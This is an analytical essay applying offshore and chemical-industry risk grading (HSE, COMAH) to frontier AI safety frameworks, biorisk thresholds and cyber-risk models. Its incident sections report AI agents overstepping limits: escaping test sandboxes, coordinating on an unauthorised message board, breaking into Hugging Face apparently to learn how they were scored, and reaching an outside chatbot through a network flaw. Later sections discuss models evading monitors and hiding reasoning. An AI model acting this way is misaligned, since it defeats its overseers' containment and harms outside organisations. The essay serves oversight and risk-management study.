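The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. OpenAI overhauled its controls in August 2026 as its models reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage. Research models stay in isolated test environments, models used by staff undergo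 alignment tests and close monitoring, and released models need protection against large-scale misuse.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The company looks for early warning signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. A model that reaches a level needs a review of its safety argument before release and, if the level concerns automated AI research, also before large-scale internal use.

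Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) comes closest to HSE's idea of proportionality. Earlier versions listed the controls for each level of capability. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. One threshold concerns sabotage by a model with aims its developer did not intend. While that risk is merely plausible, the argument can be "relatively simple" and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer needs evidence from monitoring, internal restrictions and tests of the model's behaviour.

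These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet all of them alone because, it argues, if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Operators regulated by HSE do not have this problem, since their competitors in Britain must meet the same standard.

Anthropic also uses comparisons to save work. Its policy allows it to analyse similar models together, and in July 2026 it judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with a more capable model it had already assessed. However, small differences can add up if each model is compared only with the last. If each new model were 2% more capable than the one before and passed as "similar", the eleventh would be 22% more capable than the first. A developer can prevent this by comparing every model with the same fully assessed reference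 model.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

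At CB-1, the safety argument has to cover individuals and small teams. At CB-2, it must also cover well-funded attackers who might steal the model or trick it into helping, so the developer has to test its safeguards against much more capable opponents.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company's tests showed only modest differences from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Even so, Anthropic released it with expanded biological safeguards.

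That caution was well founded. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, the first model in the series, it called its decision against CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic was already making real decisions in the grey area between the thresholds. The essay proposes adding warning levels in that area, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has removed. Like HSE's frequency bands, these would let the depth of assessment rise in smaller steps.

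Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged it below CB-2. The system card, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes at length, describes an exercise in which participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. These were the main results:

- Of 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
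- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The model thus saved a lot of time but did not supply the expert judgement on which CB-2 depends. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents regularly, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but he asks what score would have triggered the threshold and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The testers would have time to prepare if feasibility scores rose from 3 to 4 and then 5, but if someone found a way round the model's weaknesses and the next score was 8, the model would already have passed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August acknowledges a similar limitation in its section on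 misalignment, which says that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 also agreed with Anthropic's determination but found the evidence thin. It estimated that fewer than ten experts may have carried out some of the main evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated task, the human participants may have had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test could have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had also not disclosed any independent check of its biology findings. The reviewers expected this level of evaluation to be "too shallow for more powerful models".

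Small samples limit what even a perfect test can show. Suppose ten well-funded teams tried to design a new weapon with a model's help and all failed. If each team's true chance of success is p, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to about 5% when p is 0.26, so with 95% confidence the test would rule out only success rates above about 1 in 4. If the weapon could kill millions, a developer would need stronger evidence.

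### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a decision can be disputed when an estimate is close to the line. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objected, citing an estimate by METR, an independent tester of AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly 3.

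The two figures, 1.9 and 2, may measure different things. Since July, Anthropic's policy has excluded the case where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing. If the figures are comparable, the estimate fails the offshore industry's check, because the gap between them is far smaller than the uncertainty.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold it used at the time, but that it was increasingly difficult and subjective to rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic wrote a detailed report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This was sensible, because a company that lets an unclear result trigger the deeper assessment has less reason to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

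### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so grading by number of customers would have placed them in the lowest class.

OpenAI let a small outside team investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that by working together the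 agents could pursue goals that no single agent could have achieved. A test of one agent could therefore have found a low risk and missed the danger from hundreds, so a developer should also grade how many copies it runs and whether they can communicate.

After OpenAI's case became public, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

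COMAH applies to a site based on the dangerous substances present there, so a chemical company cannot exempt a chlorine tank by promising never to sell the chlorine. AI rules have tended to focus on release, though some cover internal use. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that had reached High but not Critical needed safeguards only before deployment. Anthropic's Risk Reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal deployments where a model might get round human oversight. Since the break-in, OpenAI has monitored every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

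To test whether a model can hack, the developer has to give it tools and a target, which may be the most dangerous thing anyone has yet done with it. The developer therefore needs to give the model a provisional grade before the test that determines its final grade. It could base the provisional grade on training compute and the previous model's results, then contain the new model as if it had already crossed the next threshold.

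### Three systems on the offshore scale

No AI law or company framework uses exactly HSE's two offshore dimensions, risk and complexity, but a developer could apply them as follows:

1. Use compute as a first filter, and also pick out any model trained on the answers of a model above the line.
2. Estimate the worst realistic harm, given the system's capabilities, tools and users, before giving credit for safeguards.
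3. Judge how new the system is and whether the developer can predict its behaviour.
4. Choose a starting depth, and go deeper if the result does not settle whether more safeguards are needed.
5. Repeat the exercise before internal use and before release, and whenever the tools, the number of copies or the number of users changes greatly.

The three systems below are invented, and the starting depths are a judgement.

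| System | Risk | Complexity | Starting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sorts medical scans | Moderate, limited to patients | Low: one task and measurable errors | Qualitative, with calculated error rates |
| Chatbot with 500 million users, on a well-tested model | Low for each user, high in total | Medium: familiar design, varied use | Semi-quantitative, with calculations for common harms |
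| Frontier agent that runs programs unattended | High, with no clear upper limit | High: new abilities, tools and many copies | Deepest available, with precautions where evidence is lacking |

The compute filter would exclude the classifier, even though the classifier's mistakes could kill. Suppose it reads 100,000 scans a year, of which 600 show cancer. If it misses 10% of the cancers and doctors miss 8%, it misses 60 cancers a year and they would miss 48. The hospital can measure both rates on past scans, so the calculation takes little work and the decision is fairly easy. If the classifier sorted holiday photographs, a few sentences of assessment would be enough. The EU classifies such systems by their use, and treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk whatever its compute.

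The chatbot resembles a site with low individual risk and high societal risk. If it contributes to the death of 1 user in 10 million each year, the risk to each user is a tenth of the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, but the expected total is 50 deaths a year. Halving that total would be worth about £57 million a year at HSE's value for preventing a death. The developer has records of millions of conversations, so it can estimate how often common harms occur, but it has much less evidence about rare ones. A faulty update would also reach every user at once.

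The frontier agent has neither a long record nor established good practice, so in the offshore industry's terms it belongs in context C. Until it has better evidence, the developer might limit the agent's internet access, run fewer copies or keep a person in charge of important actions. One model can also have two positions on the scale if it is released with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the hazard is the same in both. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

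Others have already proposed much of this. Besides Heim and Koessler's compute filter, the EU's code says scrutiny should be proportionate to systemic risk, and Anthropic's policy says arguments should be stronger as risks become harder to rule out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management principles in other high-risk industries. The offshore scale adds complexity as a separate factor, so a developer cannot use a low first estimate of risk to justify a shallow assessment of an unfamiliar system.

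### The case against the mapping

A plant's worst accident has physical limits: a tank holds a known amount of chlorine, and the gas becomes harmless at some distance. Almost any developer of a frontier agent can describe a route to global catastrophe, but none can say how much of it is realistic. If every frontier model has the same worst case, severity can't be used to sort them, and the grade depends on likelihood, which is much harder to estimate.

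A model may also behave differently during a test, whereas a chlorine tank is equally hazardous whether or not it is being inspected. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists the possibility that its models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a dangerous model can hide its abilities, sorting will be least reliable for the systems that most need a deep assessment.

Grading is also safer for plants than for AI systems because even the shortest plant analysis rests on good practice. AI has few standards backed by comparable experience, so a developer that does a light assessment may have little else to rely on. This is a strong reason to set minimum requirements, such as monitoring and incident reporting, for every widely used system before allowing a shallow analysis for any of them.

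Another objection is that AI companies largely write their own capability thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them. Under COMAH, Parliament sets the tonnages and a regulator reads the safety report. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. Both changes may be improvements, but a chemical company can't redefine COMAH's upper tier. Outside checks on AI companies are still limited. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study the model's effect on AI research. It did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

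Grading also makes sense because outside testers are scarce, and they would achieve very little if they had to divide their time equally between frontier agents and photograph sorters. Most of the work it saves is on simple systems, which a developer can recognise without elaborate tests. Near the frontier, finding out that a model needs only a light assessment may take almost as much work as doing a deep one. Frontier developers would therefore do better to put every substantially new agent in the top grade, and move it down only when experience with that agent justifies it.

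## Carrying out each depth of assessment for an AI system

Putting a new agent in the top grade is useful only if its developer can carry out the deep assessment. A chemical plant operator can draw on published failure rates, models of how gas spreads and decades of accident records. AI developers have some equivalents, but they have less evidence to draw on for deeper analysis.

### Good practice when standards are young

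A qualitative assessment compares the existing controls with good practice, so its quality depends on the standards that define good practice. In its governance framework, OpenAI names two that it draws on: ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Both mainly cover how an organisation should run its risk management. A code for petroleum gas is more specific and sets the distance between tanks. A developer could follow both AI standards in full and still not know whether its test environment needs a second barrier between the model and the internet.

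The EU's Code of Practice is probably the closest thing to an agreed minimum for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence expectations worldwide. Developers can also check themselves against the criteria that Stelling and colleagues adapted from other high-risk industries. But those industries' experience does not include AI, so it can't show which AI safeguards work.

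Past incidents can fill some of the gap. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face left each other messages and reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software components. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, training on a search task, found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Other developers can now check their test environments for these two routes without estimating how often an agent would find them.

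A bow-tie diagram suits this kind of assessment. The accident, an agent in training reaching the internet, goes in the middle. The two routes to it go on the left, with the barriers meant to block them: tight limits on the agent's permissions, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Monitoring and the ability to halt the agent go on the right.

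In September, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the work for two and a half hours. An analyst who drew a bow-tie diagram beforehand could have seen that its right-hand side depended on how quickly somebody made a decision. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access, and it has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

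OpenAI now regards training frontier models without an internet connection as the responsible method. If other developers and regulators agree, the industry will have a specific control to compare itself with. Fuel depots have had one since the Buncefield investigation recommended a system to prevent overfilling that is separate from the tank gauge. Until there are more controls like this for AI, a developer that says it follows good practice has shown much less than a chemical company that says the same.

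### Bands and layers of protection

The EU's code accepts risk estimates at any of the three depths, but it also requires risk modelling. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's definition of risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the "pathways" through which a risk might materialise. A developer that calls a risk "moderate" should therefore be able to show the chain of events it has in mind. But two developers could still mean very different things by "moderate" unless each states which frequencies and harms the word covers.

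*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) offers a more detailed procedure based on methods from older industries. The assessor first samples the possible hazards systematically, one aspect of the AI system at a time. For each hazard, the assessor traces causes and effects forwards and backwards, much as a chemical engineer uses event trees and fault trees. The method also includes tools for handling uncertainty and a workbook in which assessors record their reasoning. That record matters because most of the estimates will be judgements, which a reviewer can challenge only if the assessor has written down the reasons.

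Frequency bands that suit a chemical site may be too narrow for AI. Suppose a developer estimates that an agent will leak customers' data once in 300 years, but the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The true frequency could then be anywhere from once in 30 years to once in 3,000. If each band spans a factor of ten, this range touches three of them. The developer should mark all three on the matrix and base its decision on the worst, or use fewer, wider bands.

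Layer of protection analysis is also possible for AI. Suppose a company's agents attempt a seriously harmful unauthorised action 10 times a year. The isolated environment fails to contain 1 attempt in 100, and a monitor misses 1 in 20. The expected frequency of an undetected escape is:

10 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years

This is valid only if the two layers fail independently, which is doubtful. An agent skilled enough to break out may also be good at hiding what it does. Developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. If the two models share a blind spot, the monitor will tend to fail on the same occasions as the other safeguards. If the monitor misses half of the agents that have already broken out, the frequency rises to 0.05 a year, or once in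 20 years.

The developer should measure the monitor's miss rate on successful break-outs, because a rate measured on ordinary misbehaviour will be too low. It may have to stage the break-outs in a simulated network, since real ones should be rare.

### Calculating the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most complete attempt to quantify the risk of AI misuse concerns hacking. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They argue that a company that measures only a model's capabilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025),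 sets out the full method.

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment, the starting estimate without AI is:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

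The 6.4% chance of success itself comes from multiplying the chances of every step the criminals must complete, such as getting into the network, spreading through it and encrypting the files. Murray and colleagues put the chance of spreading at 65% and that of the final encryption step at 80%.

The damage figure is the sum of $650,000 for recovery and an expected ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Other sources give higher values for both the share who pay and the average payment. One survey found that 56% of victims paid and got their data back, and one security company put the average payment at $2.73 million. Those values would raise the expected ransom to about $1.5 million and make the total damage per attack 2.7 times as high, but both sources also cover larger companies.

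As a check, the researchers scaled up their ransom estimate to all such criminals worldwide and got $600 million a year, reasonably close to another firm's estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is useful, but it tests only the product of the factors. Twice as many attacks with half the chance of success would give the same total, yet a defender might respond quite differently to that case.

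The researchers used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate what AI adds. They asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a particular test. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, then estimated again after the group discussed the results. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from every expert, and the researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

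They therefore used people for only this one scenario. For the other eight, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible figures. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human and AI estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

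AI at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study's higher setting, an AI that can reliably solve all the tests, is probably a better guide to the present. The estimated risks in that setting were much higher still.

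In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. Another is a flaw in the method. The researchers calculated the average of each quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the estimates without AI are 1, 2 and 30, which average 6.5. A simulated expert who thinks that AI makes things slightly worse might raise the most likely value to 2.5 but fail to preserve the long upper tail, giving 1, 2.5 and 5. The average then drops to 2.7, and a reader who saw only the averages might conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts often narrowed the range in this way.

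The models also leave out several things:

- They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, so they give no credit for a developer's safeguards.
- They do not allow for defenders who improve their own protection, perhaps with AI.
- They estimate average yearly damage, and do not separately model the rare catastrophes that may account for much of it.
- They cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the starting frequency is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero.

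The last gap is the most serious because it led analysts to miss the danger at Buncefield. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that were already common, which gave them data but made them less likely to find unexpected ones. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

### A trial with 153 novices

Better measurements could replace some of the experts' guesses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot helps an untrained person do real laboratory work, which is one input that matters for biological weapons risk. They describe the study as the largest public randomised trial on this question. It had 153 participants, and they fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had received AI help.

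In the trial, access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks, even though chatbots had done better than experts on written tests about planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. An analyst with only those test scores might have expected a novice with a chatbot to do well at the bench, but written tests don't measure manual skill or whether a novice knows what to ask and can apply the answer.

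The result offers limited reassurance because a trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose each group had about 76 people and 5% of the unaided group finished. AI help would then have had to raise that rate to about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The trial would probably have missed a doubling to 10%, so an analyst should not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of no effect.

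The models in the trial are also more than a year old. A developer could repeat the trial with current models, but recruiting and supervising another 153 people takes time, and newer models might be out before the results. Even a perfect result would supply only one factor, and the analyst would still need to know how many people would try to make a weapon, whether they could get the materials and how many people the weapon would kill.

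### How the errors combine

Suppose a risk is the product of four factors, each of which could be wrong by ten times either way, and that the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale a factor of ten is one unit, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 units, or 100 times either way

The combined error is a factor of 100 either way, rather than 10,000, because some of the errors will probably cancel. That is still too much for HSE's framework, in which the tolerable region for the public, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, spans only a factor of 100. If the best estimate is in the middle, at 1 in 100,000, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million, a tenth of what HSE regards as broadly acceptable, to 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper limit.

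For that estimate to stay within the tolerable region, the total could be wrong by no more than ten times in either direction, so the analyst would need to know each of the four factors to within about three times. The estimate would be worse if the errors were not independent. Someone who overrates AI's hacking ability may overestimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage all at once. If all four errors are in the same direction, the total could be wrong by 10,000 times.

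The ransomware model gives an idea of how wide real ranges are. These are the simulated experts' figures for AI at the level of late 2025, with a 90% chance that the value is between the low and the high one:

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 57.8 | 16 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.18 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Chance of running malicious software there | 0.10 | 0.92 | 9 |
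| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 0.18 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $279,000 | $1,839,000 | 7 |

If these errors are independent, the five inputs together make the result uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction, not counting uncertainty in the other steps or in the number of attacks. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. Some human experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly, giving narrow ranges even when their best guess was far from everyone else's.

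Ransomware is a relatively favourable case, because it is common and several companies publish yearly figures on it. No such statistics exist for AI-assisted pandemics or for agents that escape human control. Under HSE's rule, assessments should be more quantitative as the danger rises, but for AI the data become scarcer as the danger rises. The developer of a new frontier agent needs a deep assessment but has almost no data for it, whereas data are plentiful for a scan classifier, which hardly needs one.

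AI developers have no failure data for their safeguards comparable to what even companies planning to store carbon dioxide offshore have for familiar valves and pumps. Each new model may also cause those safeguards to fail in a new way.

### Deciding without a reliable total

An analyst can respond to uncertainty with cautious assumptions, as HSE expects in a shallow assessment, but their effects multiply. If the analyst takes the worst plausible value for each of the four factors, the result is 10,000 times the best estimate, although the combined uncertainty is only a factor of 100. Almost any frontier model would fail on that basis. It is better to use best estimates for all four factors and add a single hundredfold margin at the end. Even with this method, the developer will often be unable to show that the risk is tolerable and will need other ways to justify carrying on.

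One of these is to limit what the system can do, so that the decision depends less on how often it goes wrong. Suppose a company runs ten agents that can each spend up to £1,000 a day. The most the company can lose through bad purchases is £10,000 a day, however often the agents make mistakes. The limit has to be outside the agents' control, for example at the bank. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out through an ordinary software service.

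The developer can also use an uncertain calculation to compare safeguards. On the ransomware estimate of $102 million a year, a safeguard that stops half of the groups would save $51 million, and one that cuts the chance of success by a quarter would save about $26 million. If the true number of attacks is a tenth of the estimate, the savings fall to $5.1 million and $2.6 million, but the first safeguard still saves twice as much. However, if the first safeguard costs $20 million, whether it is worth buying depends on the true number of attacks. Murray and colleagues likewise think their results are more useful for setting priorities than for measuring the total.

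*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) considers whether AI companies should set limits on risk, as other industries do, in addition to their capability thresholds. A company could compare its estimated risk directly with the limit, or it could use the limit indirectly to help set its capability thresholds and then base its decisions mainly on capability tests. The indirect approach is safer while risk estimates are as poor as they are now.

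To see how it might work, suppose that an AI model had to meet HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If 100 groups a year tried to build a weapon with the model's help, each could have a chance of success of no more than:

1/5,000 ÷ 100 = 2 in a million

To demonstrate this by experiment with 95% confidence, testers would need about 1.5 million attempts without a success. That is impractical, so the company has to find something it can test, such as whether the model can guide a novice through the step at which most attackers fail, and set its capability threshold there. The risk limit makes the company state how many attackers it expects and what success rate it considers tolerable, so that outsiders can dispute those figures. It does not settle whether to release the model.

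### How OpenAI reviews its safety cases

A developer can also make a safety case without calculating a final risk. For example, it might claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and support this with the network's design and the results of attempted break-outs. A reviewer can test each claim separately. HSE accepts offshore safety cases that rely partly on this kind of reasoning, but it expects the reasoning to be based on good practice, and little good practice exists for AI.

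In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

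Under rules OpenAI published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The review covers the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

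Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. That phrase is no vaguer than "as low as reasonably practicable", but inspectors and courts have spent decades working out what the British phrase requires. The people who apply OpenAI's test work for the company, which would lose money from a delay.

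OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover access to a secure place on site, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot could give the assessors much better evidence than a finished report would. OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision, so the assessors lack the kind of power HSE has to keep an offshore platform from starting up.

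Outside assessors would be especially useful for claims about containment. OpenAI tests its isolated environments by having teams of its strongest existing models try to break out. If they fail, that is good evidence that the environment can contain those models, but the model in training may be stronger. The safety case should therefore cover what happens if the isolation fails. During research, OpenAI's main safeguard against such a failure is monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

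### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

The AI Security Institute has found that this safeguard is becoming less reliable. In May 2026 it warned that oversight of AI was likely to get harder, and it has since tracked the properties relevant to oversight when testing frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

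A monitor usually checks an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. According to AISI, models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so the text may omit important steps. They are also better at controlling what the text shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

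These were tests, and a model that can hide its reasoning when asked will not necessarily do so unprompted. But a safety case must cover what a model could do as well as what it usually does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

A small fall in a monitor's performance can greatly increase the risk. The monitor in the earlier example caught 95% of harmful actions. If it catches only 80% with the next model, it misses four times as many, and the expected frequency of an undetected escape rises from once in 200 years to once in 50. A chemical plant's operator can replace a worn valve with an identical new one and restore the old failure rate, but a developer can't restore a monitor's performance this way if it fell because the model became more capable.

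A monitoring result should therefore expire when the model changes. During training and again before release, OpenAI assesses how easy its models are to monitor, so it has a chance to notice a decline. To act on these assessments, the developer could decide beforehand on the lowest detection rate it will accept for each level of access. If a model fell below that rate, the developer would remove some of its tools or run fewer copies of it until a better monitor was available.
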